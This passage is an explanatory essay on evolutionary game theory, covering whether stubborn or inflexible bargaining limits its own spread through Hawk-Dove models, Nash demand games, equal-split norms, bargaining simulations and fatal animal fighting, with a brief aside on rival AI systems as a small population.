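| 9 | 11% | 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

In the Nash demand game, two players who each demand 6 out of 10 always lose everything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they lose a third of the prize on average. They would lose little if their ideas of fairness differed slightly, but most of the prize if they differed widely.

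The calculation changes if refusal leads to something worse than no deal. If refusal leaves each player with −10, the responder has to refuse only about one time in sixteen to make keeping 6 unprofitable for the proposer. If refusal instead leaves the responder with −1,000 and the proposer still with −10, the responder has to refuse just as often, and it loses about 59 on average when it could have had 4 by accepting. The rule is therefore a poor defence against a threat that would hurt the target far more than the threatener.

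Refusing a greedy offer also doesn't obviously work against a proposer that can no longer change it. But a comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible. If most immovable opponents were once greedy agents who bound themselves and hid the fact, refusing all of them would make that trick less attractive. The post's author doubted at first that refusal could deter an agent too simple to predict it, but later thought it might if the refusal followed from simple reasoning that such an agent could imagine.

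An agent that was inflexible from the start never made such a decision, so refusing its offer can't deter it. But if it always demands 6, the refusals reduce its average payoff from 6 to just under 5.

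## Whether stubbornness limits its own spread

Refusing an inflexible agent's demands makes that agent less successful, even if it can't change its demands in response. Where successful agents multiply or attract imitators, less successful ones become rarer, so selection for inflexibility might be self-limiting. While inflexible agents are rare, they mostly meet responsive agents, who yield to them. As they become common, they meet each other more often and lose more in clashes, until they do no better than anyone else and stop spreading.

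### The Hawk and Dove model

The argument comes from research on animal fights. In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but don't attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain such restraint by its benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked whether it could benefit the individual animal. They simulated contests between animals with fixed strategies. A "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics and fought on until it was badly hurt or its opponent retreated. A "Mouse" never used dangerous tactics and retreated as soon as its opponent used them.

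The simpler version that became standard has only two strategies, Hawk and Dove. Two animals meet at random and compete for a prize worth *V*. A Dove gives way to a Hawk, which takes the whole prize. Two Doves get half each on average. Two Hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*, and the other takes the prize, so each Hawk averages (*V* − *C*)/2. The table shows the payoffs for *V* = 10 and *C* = 50.

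| Average payoff | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −20 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

If 1 percent of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 9.7 and a Dove 4.95, so Hawks spread. If half are Hawks, a Hawk averages −5 and a Dove 2.5, so Hawks decline. The population settles at the share of Hawks, *p*, where both do equally well:

*p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V* = (1 − *p*)*V*/2, which gives *p* = *V*/*C*.

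Here the equilibrium share of Hawks is 10/50, or 20 percent, so two Hawks fight in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of meetings. Every animal averages 4 per meeting, compared with 5 in a population of only Doves. According to a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's book on the subject, the strategies must do equally well at equilibrium, because otherwise the better one would still be spreading.

Maynard Smith pointed out that a stable mix can take two forms. For example, a fifth of the animals may be Hawks all their lives, or every animal may act as a Hawk in a fifth of its contests. Fights are equally common in both populations, but only the first contains agents that are inflexible by nature.

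### Three things "self-limiting" can mean

The claim that stubbornness limits itself can mean that stubborn agents never make up the whole population, that conflict becomes rare, or that the population avoids serious loss. The model supports some of these claims better than others.

The Hawk-Dove model supports the claim that stubborn agents stay below 100 percent of the population as long as *C* is greater than *V*. Two Hawks who fight then average less than 0, which is what a Dove gets by giving way, so a few Doves can do better in a population of Hawks. If *C* is smaller than *V*, even fighting an equal opponent is better on average than giving way, and Hawks take over completely.

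Fights are rare only if *C* is much greater than *V*, because the share of meetings that end in a fight is (*V*/*C*)². With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 12, 83 percent of animals are Hawks and 69 percent of meetings end in a fight. Maynard Smith and Price's figures also imply frequent fighting if Hawk and Mouse are the only strategies. In their simulation, winning added 60 to an animal's payoff, a serious injury subtracted 100, and a short contest added up to 20 for the time and energy saved. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other and 80 against Mice, while Mice averaged 19.5 against Hawks and 29 against each other. Maynard Smith and Price did not make the calculation, but these averages imply that a population of Hawks and Mice would settle at about 57 percent Hawks, with nearly a third of contests between two Hawks.

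As for the loss, each fight costs the two animals *C* between them. The average loss per meeting is therefore

(*V*/*C*)² × *C* = *V*²/*C*.

With *V* = 10 and *C* = 50, the average loss from injuries is 2 per meeting, or 1 per animal, which lowers each animal's average payoff from 5 to 4. Doubling *C*, the harm from an injury, makes fights a quarter as frequent, so the total loss halves.

| Cost of injury (prize = 10) | Share of Hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average loss per meeting, both animals together | Average payoff per animal |
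|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 83% | 69% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 20% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 4.95 |

More severe injuries reduce the total loss from fighting only once an injury does more harm than the prize is worth. Below that point, every animal is a Hawk, so any increase in the harm adds directly to the loss. When the harm equals the value of the prize, the total loss does too.

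In a settled population, the average loss never exceeds the prize, however terrible a fight would be. When an injury means a loss of 1,000, only one meeting in ten thousand ends in a fight, but that fight destroys a hundred times the value of the prize. A large population can absorb such losses, but the average offers little reassurance when there are only a few contestants and one fight could destroy them all.

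The population also needs time to settle. Suppose that 20 percent are Hawks when a new weapon raises the loss from an injury from 50 to 1,000. At first, 4 percent of meetings still end in a fight, and the average loss per meeting jumps from 2 to 40. That average falls to 0.1 only after most of the Hawks have disappeared.

Harm to bystanders doesn't reduce the share of Hawks if it falls equally on Hawks and Doves. Suppose that every fight in the main example also does 1,000 in damage to bystanders. The population still settles at 20 percent Hawks, and bystanders lose an average of 40 per meeting, four times the prize. So the model gives no reason to expect a small total loss when the worst damage falls on bystanders.

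### Opponents who fight back

In the full five-strategy simulation, Hawks fared much worse. They averaged −18.1 against Retaliators, which start peacefully but fight back if an opponent uses dangerous tactics. Retaliators averaged 29 against each other. Maynard Smith and Price expected the population to consist mainly of Retaliators, or of a similar type that occasionally tests whether its opponent will fight back. Only mutation would keep a few Hawks in the population. Conflict would then be rare, even though an injured animal loses less than twice what a winner gains.

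But the Retaliators drive the Hawks out by refusing to yield, so this isn't a case of stubbornness limiting itself. Refusing to yield also hurts Retaliators while Hawks are common. Against a Hawk, a Retaliator averages −22.3, the worst result of any of the five strategies. In a population with only Hawks and Retaliators, the payoffs imply that Retaliators would spread once they made up about 6 percent.

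Peace among Retaliators can also weaken itself, because Mice do just as well as Retaliators when nobody attacks, so selection doesn't remove them. Once Mice exceed 7 percent of the population, the type that tests its opponents replaces the ordinary Retaliator because it can exploit the Mice.

Mouse is the best strategy against a Hawk, so animals would gain by recognising Hawks and avoiding them. Other animals could then gain by faking uncontrollable rage, and their opponents by calling the bluff. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that an animal might therefore benefit from being reckless in a way that others could not fake. They gave musth, a periodic state in male elephants, as a possible example. During musth, glands on the male's head secrete a dark fluid that other elephants can see and smell. Other elephants avoid him, and he may keep a higher rank for some time afterwards.

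### Why bargainers may become moderately tough

Visible toughness is also central to the bargaining model in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004). Unlike a Hawk or a Dove, a bargainer in this model can be tough to any degree. Bargainers meet at random, and those with higher real gains become more common. The whole population ends up moderately tough under a certain class of bargaining rules.

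In an example from *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004), a seller and a buyer each have a private value for an item, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. While bargaining, a tough seller becomes convinced that the item is worth more to her than it really is, and a tough buyer that it is worth less to him. Each side knows how tough the other is and adjusts its offers, so toughness brings better prices, but it also prevents some sales that would have benefited both.

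In the example, the two sides submit sealed prices and trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. When neither side is biased toward toughness, they trade in 28 percent of meetings, and each side gains about 0.070 on average. If the seller overvalues the item by 0.1 and the buyer is unbiased, the model's payoff formula gives the seller 0.074 and the buyer 0.051. Buyers have the same incentive to be biased, and the population settles with both sides biased by 0.1. They then trade in 18 percent of meetings, and each side averages 0.054, almost a quarter less than when neither was biased. Heifetz and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

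Extreme toughness limits itself in this model. Against a buyer with a bias of 0.1, a seller with a bias of 0.3 would average only 0.046, because she would miss too many sales. The best degree of toughness also falls slightly as the opponent gets tougher, from about 0.11 against an unbiased opponent to 0.10 against one with a bias of 0.1. But moderate toughness spreads to everyone, whereas most animals in the main Hawk and Dove example remain Doves. More negotiations fail than in an unbiased population, and everyone is worse off on average.

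The result requires each side's average gain from a completed trade to be less than a third of the range of possible values. If *P* is the probability of trade without any toughness, and *S* and *B* are the seller's and buyer's expected gains per meeting, then *S*/*P* and *B*/*P* must both be below 1/3. In the example, both are 1/4. A small amount of toughness *t* raises the seller's payoff by *P* × *t* through better prices but lowers it by about 3*S* × *t* through lost and less profitable trades, so it benefits her only if *P* is greater than 3*S*. The condition excludes rules under which only the most profitable trades go through. Heifetz and colleagues report that virtually all the equilibria they found in the bargaining literature satisfy it.

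Even a very tough bargainer in this model adapts its offers to its opponent, so it is not strictly inflexible, and when it fails to make a deal, it loses only the trade. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) applies selection to a setting where disagreement can lead to conflict. It finds a similar trade-off, in which "irrational" toughness wins better bargains but also causes more wasteful conflict.

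Toughness may not survive if opponents can't see it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) examines the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses it. Selection eliminates tough responders, who are committed to refusing low offers, if proposers can't directly observe that commitment, because a hidden commitment wins no concessions. But in a two-stage version of the Nash demand game, tough bargaining survives and can waste almost the entire prize, so selection doesn't always protect a population from serious loss.

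### Why costlier conflict can have opposite effects

In the Hawk and Dove model, fights are rarer when injuries are more harmful, but Baliga and Sjöström found that war can be more likely when it would do more harm. The models differ in what an inflexible agent can take from one that yields. A Hawk takes *V* from a Dove however harmful a fight would be, while a committed side in the other model can demand more when war would do more harm.

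The same change to the Hawk and Dove model shows the difference. Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and an injury subtracts 6. Two Hawks then average 2 points each. A Hawk that meets a Dove can demand 8, because the Dove would get no more than 2 by fighting. Hawks do as well as Doves against Hawks and get 8 instead of 5 against Doves, so they take over. If an injury subtracts 8, a Hawk can demand 9, and its advantage against Doves grows from 3 to 4. If an injury subtracts 10, a Hawk can demand the whole prize. Beyond that, worse injuries only make fights between Hawks more harmful, and the number of Hawks starts to fall, as in the original model.

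Stubbornness therefore limits itself in this version only when a clash is worse than losing the entire prize. When a clash is less harmful than that, making it more damaging increases the reward for stubbornness. Heifetz and colleagues found a similar effect when a third party pays bargainers for reaching a deal, which gives them more to lose by disagreeing. With a payment of one third to each side, the toughness that evolves rises from 0.10 to about 0.17. They note that the threat of costly bankruptcy proceedings works like such a payment, because debtors and creditors can avoid the cost by reaching an agreement.

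In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side can gain more from committing when the other commits too. If selection worked on a game like that, stubbornness could become more advantageous as it spread.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that stubbornness limits its own spread depends on several premises:

1. A clash must be worse for an inflexible agent than giving way would be. Maynard Smith and Price noted that this fails if an animal has only one chance in its life to win a mate, because retreating is then as bad as a serious injury. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, likewise found that constant fighting can be stable when animals without a territory die young and rarely find another chance to get one.

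2. A responsive agent must be able to give way before it gets hurt. Maynard Smith and Price wrote that Hawk would become stable if the chance of injury from each attack rose from 10 to 90 percent, because striking first would pay. This can only be true if the first attack can injure even an animal that means to retreat.

3. Inflexible agents must meet each other more often as they become common. If they could recognise and avoid each other, they could go on exploiting responsive agents without paying for clashes.

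4. The rewards for stubbornness must not grow fast enough to make up for the extra clashes. The standard model treats the prize and the cost of injury as fixed, but Kokko and colleagues argue that both depend on how the population behaves. When fights are frequent, for example, a territory is worth less because its owner faces more challenges.

5. The losses must fall on the inflexible agents themselves and reduce their numbers faster than new ones appear.

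6. The population must be large and have time to adapt. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) finds that in small groups, such as the countries of one region, selection widens the range of peaceful divisions that players reject in favour of violence.

7. Inflexible agents must make demands that are incompatible with each other. Two Hawks always clash because each insists on the whole prize.

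## Why selection can favour agents who rigidly demand half

Two agents that each insist on half of a prize never clash, however rigid they are. In the Hawk and Dove model, every inflexible agent wants the whole prize, so clashes become rarer only if inflexible agents become rarer. If inflexible agents can differ in how much they demand, selection may remove those that demand more than half without removing inflexibility itself.

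In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) studied how selection acts on a population of inflexible agents and responsive ones, who can recognise an opponent's strategy. He found that when everyone knows the size of the prize, selection favours inflexible agents who insist on at least half, and the outcome is always an equal split.

### Who can invade whom

Suppose the prize is 100, and agents who fail to agree get nothing. A responsive agent accepts whatever the other agent's fixed demand leaves, and two responsive agents split the prize equally. The table shows what the agent in each row gets from a meeting.

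| | Meets fixed 40 | Meets fixed 50 | Meets fixed 60 | Meets responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fixed 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Fixed 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Responsive | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

In a population of responsive agents, everyone gets 50. A greedy agent that demands 60 gets 60 from each of them, so greedy agents spread. They stop spreading at 20 percent of the population, where greedy and responsive agents both average 48. Two greedy agents then clash in 4 percent of meetings, as often as Hawks fight in the main Hawk and Dove example. An agent that demands 50 can't spread in this population, because it gets nothing from the greedy agents and averages only 40.

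The mix lasts only if nobody can demand more than 60. An agent that demands all 100 gets everything from responsive agents and nothing from anyone else, for an average of 80. Such agents displace the other two types until almost everyone demands the whole prize and almost every meeting fails. Agents that demand 50 can then spread, because they get 50 from each other while the rest get next to nothing. A mix of agents that demand 40 and agents that demand 60 could also grow, but its members would average only 40. A responsive agent would average 53 among them, so responsive agents would return and greedy ones would follow.

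A population in which everyone demands 50 is much harder to invade. An agent that demands 60 or 100 gets nothing there, and one that demands 40 gets 40. A responsive agent gets 50 like everyone else, so it can enter but has no advantage.

If responsive agents become too common, however, greed pays again. Let *r* be their share of the population, and suppose that everyone else demands 50. An agent that demands *d*, where *d* is more than 50, gets *d* from responsive agents and nothing from the others, or *d* × *r* on average. It does better than the rest if

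*r* > 50/*d*.

A demand of 60 does better than a demand of 50 only if more than five sixths of the population is responsive, but a demand of 100 does better once more than half is. The equal split is therefore safe from higher demands as long as more than half of all agents insist on 50.

Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, report that Ellingsen proved the same condition for his model. The only neutrally stable populations are those in which more than half the agents rigidly demand 50 and the rest are responsive. In a neutrally stable population, newcomers can do as well as existing agents but no better. Responsive agents would accept less than half from a greedy opponent, and they get 50 only because the rigid agents make greed unprofitable.

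Ellingsen's 1995 working paper of the same title describes the winning strategy as accepting any share of at least half and rejecting less. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, reached a similar conclusion about agents who respond by some rule to a sample of past demands. Rules can be stable only if they lead everyone to act as if hardwired to make the same demand, and the only neutrally stable demand is half.

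Ellingsen's result depends on agents recognising each other's strategies. Dawid and Dermietzel note that he assumes some kind of truthful communication without describing how it works. The assumption matters because a responsive agent that mistook an opponent rigidly demanding 50 for one rigidly demanding 40 would demand 60 and get nothing.

Selection can also favour fairness without favouring rigidity. In Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, pairs of agents play a version of the Nash demand game repeatedly and learn from experience. Some care only about their own share, while others also dislike unequal outcomes. The second kind earns more on average and takes over under a broad range of assumptions. But in one example, with a prize of 10, such an agent assigns a value of 1.25 to getting 2.5 while its opponent gets 7.5, which is better than the 0 it would get from a clash. It would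 therefore give in to an opponent it knew to be fixed on 7.5, whereas an agent that rigidly demanded half would not.

### When the size of the prize varies

Insisting on half is harder when nobody knows how much there will be to divide. Ellingsen found that in sufficiently noisy environments, responsive agents survive alongside greedy inflexible ones, and some meetings end in conflict. The reason, he wrote in his working paper, is that "flexibility attracts greediness".

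An example, which is not Ellingsen's, shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be 60 or 140, so it still averages 100, and inflexible agents must fix their demands before they know which it will be. Two agents that each demand 50 agree when the prize is 140 but clash when it is 60, so each averages 25. A responsive agent that meets one of them takes the remaining 10 or 90 and averages 50. Responsive agents now have an advantage in a population of agents that rigidly demand 50, so they spread.

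Once responsive agents are common, a greedy agent that demands 60 can exploit them, because it gets 60 from each one whatever the size of the prize. Against another greedy agent, it gets 60 only when the prize is 140, for an average of 30. The population settles with equal numbers of greedy and responsive agents, and both types average 45. A quarter of meetings are between two greedy agents, and half of these fail, so 12.5 percent of all meetings end without a deal. In this population, an agent that demanded 50 would average only 37.5, and one that demanded 140 would average 35.

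An agent could instead commit to half of whatever the prize turned out to be. If everyone did so, they would average 50, and an agent that demanded a fixed 60 would average only 30. But a single agent following this rule in the mix of greedy and responsive agents would average 42.5, so the rule could not spread while it was rare. The rule also works only if both sides see the same prize before they make their demands. Two states that disagree about what a territory is worth could each sincerely demand half and still clash.

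### Simulations in which the equal split breaks down

Even when the size of the prize is known, the equal split may not last. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents that bargained in random pairs for 50,000 periods. An agent could demand a fixed share of the prize, in multiples of 10 percent from 0 to 100, or it could be responsive. Agents occasionally copied the strategy of a successful agent, and each copy had a 1 percent chance of mutating into a random strategy. The one difference from the Nash demand game was that agents shared any unclaimed part of the prize in proportion to their demands.

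When Dawid and Dermietzel left out the responsive strategy, almost all agents soon settled on demanding half. When they included it, the equal split repeatedly collapsed. In one run, nearly all agents insisted on half until shortly before period 20,000. Mutation then produced a few agents that demanded only 20 percent. Responsive agents earned more from these than rigid agents did and, helped by chance, became a substantial part of the population.

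Around period 23,000, mutation produced a few agents that demanded the whole prize. They spread quickly at the expense of the responsive agents and then had nobody left to exploit, so average payoffs fell close to zero. Later, pairs of matching demands appeared, with some agents demanding more than half and others the remainder. Responsive agents returned and profited from these agents, and greedy agents followed. Demands stayed inflated for almost 10,000 periods before agents that demanded half took over again.

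This behaviour is consistent with Ellingsen's result. His populations are stable only if most agents are rigid. But while nobody is greedy, responsive agents do just as well as rigid ones, so the rigid majority can gradually disappear by chance, as Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators can.

The damage depended heavily on how agents learned. In one version, every 50 periods, each agent copied the strategy of the most successful of five randomly chosen agents. Over 20 runs, demands differed from half by an average of 0.22 of the prize. An agreement gives each side 0.5 of the prize on average, so the agents' average payoff of 0.297 per meeting implies that about 41 percent of meetings failed. When everyone copied the most successful agent in the whole population, the average difference fell to 0.03 and payoffs rose to 0.46, which implies that only about 8 percent failed. In a run of this kind,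 the equal split broke down more often, because two simultaneous mutations could be enough to start a collapse, but the population also recovered much faster.

Dawid and Dermietzel report that the pattern holds for other reasonable population sizes and mutation rates. Carpenter's earlier simulations, with 1,000 agents and no mutation, mostly followed the path that standard evolutionary theory predicts, but they reached the equal split only if enough agents demanded half.

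The rigid agents in these simulations were also more rigid than Ellingsen's working paper requires. An agent that accepted any share of half or more could have taken 80 against an opponent that demanded 20, just as a responsive agent did. The responsive agents would not have had the advantage that helped them spread before the collapse, although they could still have multiplied by chance.

### Conventions about who gives way

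Demanding half has the advantage that two agents can both do it without knowing anything about each other. As LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* explains, half is the only demand that divides the whole prize when both sides make it. A 60/40 split works only if both sides can tell who should get the larger share.

Ownership can settle contests over territory, as arriving first could in Maynard Smith's waiting contests. Biologists call an animal's strategy "bourgeois" if it fights like a Hawk when it is the owner and gives way like a Dove when it is the intruder. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 10 and an injury is worth −50. Two bourgeois animals never fight, because the intruder always gives way. If each is the owner half of the time, it averages 5, compared with 4 in the stable mix of Hawks and Doves. In a bourgeois population, a Hawk gets 10 as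 an owner but averages −20 as an intruder, or −5 overall, and a Dove averages 2.5, so neither can invade.

When both animals believe they are the owner, the convention fails and they average −20 each. If this happened in 4 percent of meetings, the average payoff would fall from 5 to 4, and a bourgeois population would do no better than the mix of Hawks and Doves. The Irish Times' *Another Life* quotes a study of speckled wood butterflies in which contests escalated only when both "thought" they were the resident. The Chinese and Indian border patrols may also have both mistakenly believed they were the owner.

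Such mistakes don't necessarily destroy the convention. According to *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, respect for ownership can be stable under a wider range of conditions if intruders sometimes believe they are owners. But even a stable convention can lead to fights when ownership is unclear.

The speckled wood butterfly was once a leading example of animals that respect ownership purely as a convention. In 1976, Nick Davies removed males from their sunlit patches in a wood near Oxford and let newcomers settle there. When he released the original owners, the newcomers won every contest, even if they had held the patch for only a minute or two. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Davies 1978*, Davies said he had been too quick to see this as an arbitrary convention. He now suspects that ownership usually goes with a real difference in fighting ability, and that his intruders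 gave up because another patch would soon become free. Kemp and Wiklund, in *Residency effects in animal contests*, also reject ownership as an arbitrary signal in this species.

Kokko and colleagues think the wider evidence is inconclusive, because experiments often can't separate an animal's willingness to fight from the result of the contest. In their model, a population that starts with no respect for ownership is most likely to end up with full or partial respect, even if owners and intruders fight equally well. Under partial respect, owners always defend their territory and intruders sometimes challenge them, so some fighting continues.

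### When the two sides are in unequal positions

Evolutionary work on fairness usually models two people in identical positions who divide a windfall. In *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, Bruner (2020) studied more complicated cases and found that evolution strongly tends towards the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. But in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, Bruner (2018) found that when agents follow general norms that apply to many kinds of problems, the utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the gains, is privileged because it is stable. The division that evolution favours therefore depends on whether agents learn what to do in one situation or learn a rule for many.

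The two solutions can differ widely. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of something, each worth 3 points to A and 1 to B. The table compares the two solutions with a third idea of fairness, that both sides should benefit equally.

| Idea of fairness | Units for A | Units for B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
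| Utilitarian solution | 100 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

If A rigidly follows the Nash solution and B insists on equal benefit, A demands 50 units, B demands 75, and both get nothing. If A is a utilitarian and B follows the Nash solution, their demands add up to 150. Even under Yudkowsky's rule, such wide disagreements would waste much of the prize.

A single evolutionary model can support many divisions. Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Stability in Bargaining with an Asymmetric Breakdown Point*, studied two players who take turns making offers. If negotiations break down, one player still gets something and the other gets nothing. Selection favours strategies with higher payoffs and, when payoffs are equal, simpler ones. If the fallback is worth more than half the prize, any division that gives the player with the fallback at least that much can be stable.

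Suppose that if bargaining fails, the stronger player gets 60 percent of the prize and the weaker player gets nothing. One population could settle on giving the stronger player 65 percent, and another on 90 percent. Within each population, everyone agrees at once, and rigidity does no harm. But if a stronger player used to 90 percent meets a weaker player used to 35, and neither can adjust, their demands add up to 125 percent. The stronger player gets 60 percent instead of the 65 on offer, and the weaker player gets nothing instead of 10. Sanktjohanser's stubborn players, who choose their own demand, could avoid this clash if they knew the other population's custom, but agents that inherited a fixed demand could not.

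## Conditions under which stubbornness does not limit itself

The argument that stubbornness limits its own spread fits a large population of animals that fight often, bear the injuries from their own fights and can expect a decent life if they retreat. Conflicts between a few powerful rivals may meet none of these conditions.

### A handful of rivals

A Dove that gives way to a Hawk avoids injury but lets the Hawk take the prize. This hardly changes how well Hawks do on average in a population of thousands, but it can matter a great deal in a small one, because a strategy spreads by doing better than its rivals, even if all of the strategies are doing badly.

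Suppose that *n* agents each meet all the others once, and that all but one are Hawks. The Dove gives way every time and gets 0. Each Hawk takes *V* from the Dove and fights the other *n* − 2 Hawks, averaging (*V* − *C*)/2 per fight. The Hawks do better than the Dove if

(*n* − 2)(*V* − *C*)/2 + *V* > 0, which gives *C* < *V* × *n*/(*n* − 2).

| Number of agents | Cost of injury below which Hawks do better than a single Dove (prize = 10) |
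|---|---|
| 2 | no limit |
| 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 10.2 |
| very many | 10 |

When the only two agents are a Hawk and a Dove, the Hawk has no other Hawk to fight. It gets the prize and the Dove gets nothing, however harmful a fight would have been.

Suppose there are three agents and an injury costs 25. If all three are Hawks, each fights twice, for an average total payoff of −15. If one becomes a Dove, its payoff rises to 0. The other two now fight once each and also take the prize of 10 from the Dove, so they average −7.5 + 10 = 2.5. The Dove has gained 15 points but now has the lowest payoff of the three.

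Small populations also have a larger share of Hawks when injuries are severe enough to keep Hawks from taking over. In the main example, with a prize worth 10 and an injury that subtracts 50 from the payoff, a large population settles at 20 percent Hawks. In a population of ten, Hawks and Doves do equally well when three agents, or 30 percent, are Hawks.

These results hold only if strategies spread according to their relative success, as they do when the population always returns to the same size or when agents copy whoever is doing best. An agent that wants only the highest payoff for itself would rather be the Dove with 0 than one of three Hawks with −15.

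In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath apply a similar test of relative success to war among a small number of states. The players form random pairs, and each pair can accept a given division of a prize of 1 or fight over it. Fighters choose how much to spend, and whoever spends more has a better chance of winning. If two equally strong players each maximise their own payoff, both spend 0.25 on a fight and can expect 0.25 from it, so they accept any share of at least 0.25. Evolutionarily stable players reject any share below

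¼ × *n*/(*n* − 1).

With four players in the population, a player accepts no less than a third of the prize. Each fighter also spends a third, which leaves it an expected payoff of about 0.17. A player offered 0.30 turns it down, even though it can expect little more than half as much from fighting. With only two players, each insists on half, and a fight uses up the whole prize. A player still refuses 0.49, because accepting would leave it slightly behind its rival, while a fight would leave them level on average.

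A stronger player demands more. If one of the four is twice as strong as its opponent, it insists on at least 0.52 and so refuses an equal split, whereas a player who cared only about its own payoff would accept 0.44.

In this model, however, the two sides' minimum demands never add up to more than the prize. The players fight because they can't negotiate a different division from the one on offer. The model explains why players in small populations are harder to satisfy, but not why they would make incompatible demands.

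Konrad and Morath cite laboratory experiments in which people turned down peaceful divisions even though this left them worse off. In one, equally strong players rejected a share of 0.30, although fighting reduced both sides' expected payoffs to about 0.12. These rejections fit the model, but people who simply dislike unequal divisions would behave the same way.

It is also unclear how strongly selection acts on states. Konrad and Morath suggest that successful governments keep making decisions the same way, while unsuccessful ones lose power or change their approach. Their model assumes this process repeats forever with a constant number of players. A few rival AI systems would also be a small population, but the model's result would apply to them only if a similar process selected among them.

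### Rivals with nothing to lose

How much an animal loses by being defeated depends on what it could have had by retreating. If defeat means death, it loses everything it could have expected from the rest of its life.

Suppose two evenly matched animals compete for a prize worth 10 offspring, and the loser of a fight dies. An animal that could expect 30 offspring after retreating should retreat, because fighting gives it an even chance of 40 or nothing, an average of 20. If it could expect only 3 after retreating, fighting gives it an even chance of 13 or nothing, an average of 6.5, so it should fight. The two choices are equally good when the rest of its life is worth as much as the prize.

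Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, studied this trade-off in a model where a fight continues until one animal gives up or dies. They found that the balance between the value of the prize and the value of the future is an important influence on fatal fighting. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* gives a condition that also covers relatives. Fatal fighting can evolve if

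value of the future / value of the prize < 1 − *r*,

where *r* measures how closely the contestants are related. It is 0 for unrelated animals and one half for full brothers in most species. With a prize of 10, unrelated animals may fight to the death if their future is worth less than 10, and brothers if it is worth less than 5.

Kinship doesn't prevent fatal fights if the loser would have almost no future anyway. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, gives the example of young honeybee queens. At most one can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related.

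A tiny worm that breeds inside dead insects provides more detailed evidence. Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014), in *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, put pairs of males in drops of insect blood. In 26 of 36 pairs, one male was dead within 24 hours, while all 36 males kept alone behaved normally. In another experiment, they separated the winner and loser of each of 54 fights and gave each male two females. Fifty-three winners fertilised at least one female, but only eight losers did. In groups of up to 16 males, fighting usually continued until at most one was alive.

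The males' willingness to fight depended on how they had grown up. Some worms leave a crowded insect as juveniles and invade a new one, where they usually find few rivals. A male that wins there may father much of a population that can reach 300,000. Other males grow up inside the insect where they hatched, among many competitors and close relatives. When Zenner and colleagues tested both kinds under the same conditions, at least one male died in 58 percent of pairs of invaders and in 13 percent of pairs of males that had grown up where they hatched.

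The number of rivals also seemed to matter inside real insects, where more than 20 percent of males died on average when there were fewer than 50 of them, and a smaller share died when there were more. If one of fifty males kills a rival, most of the benefit goes to the other 48. But larger groups did not fight less in the drops of blood, perhaps because the males had little room to avoid each other. Zenner and colleagues also warn that raising males alone may have made them more aggressive, although more than half of the males raised in mixed groups died too.

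Moore et al. (2008) saw no sign that the males they studied sized each other up before fighting. They note that theory predicts fighting without assessment when animals risk serious harm for a resource of great value to their future. An animal that fights this way is close to inflexible, so high stakes can favour inflexibility even when a fight is likely to be fatal.

### Conventions that create permanent losers

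Grafen (1987) argued in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that the "bourgeois" convention, which can prevent fights by having intruders give way to owners, can also undermine itself. If everyone respects ownership, owners keep their territories for a long time, which makes a territory more valuable. Animals without one have little hope of getting one peacefully, so they lose little by risking their lives in a fight.

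Suppose a territory yields 10 offspring, and an intruder that always retreats has a 2 percent chance of ever finding a vacant one, so it can expect 0.2 offspring on average. If it instead attacks an owner, with a 10 percent chance of winning and certain death if it loses, it can expect 1. Attacking is therefore better for the intruder, even though it will probably die. Grafen calls this the desperado effect.

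The effect occurs only where territories last, animals need one to breed, and vacant ones are rare. Grafen noted that the speckled wood butterfly's short-lived sunlit patches meet none of these conditions. Male lions may respect each other's claim to a female for a similar reason, since each dispute concerns only one of the many females a male may mate with in his life.

The same problem affects any rule that makes some animals lose for life. If larger animals always win and adults stop growing, the smallest adults have no reason to respect the rule. A rule that favours older animals is safer because young ones can expect to benefit later, while a rule that favours the young would fail because old animals could not expect to win in future. Grafen concluded that animals should fight seriously over long-term territories even at the risk of death. A convention can still settle small disputes,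 but it is least reliable in the most important ones.

### When a longer future makes conflict more likely

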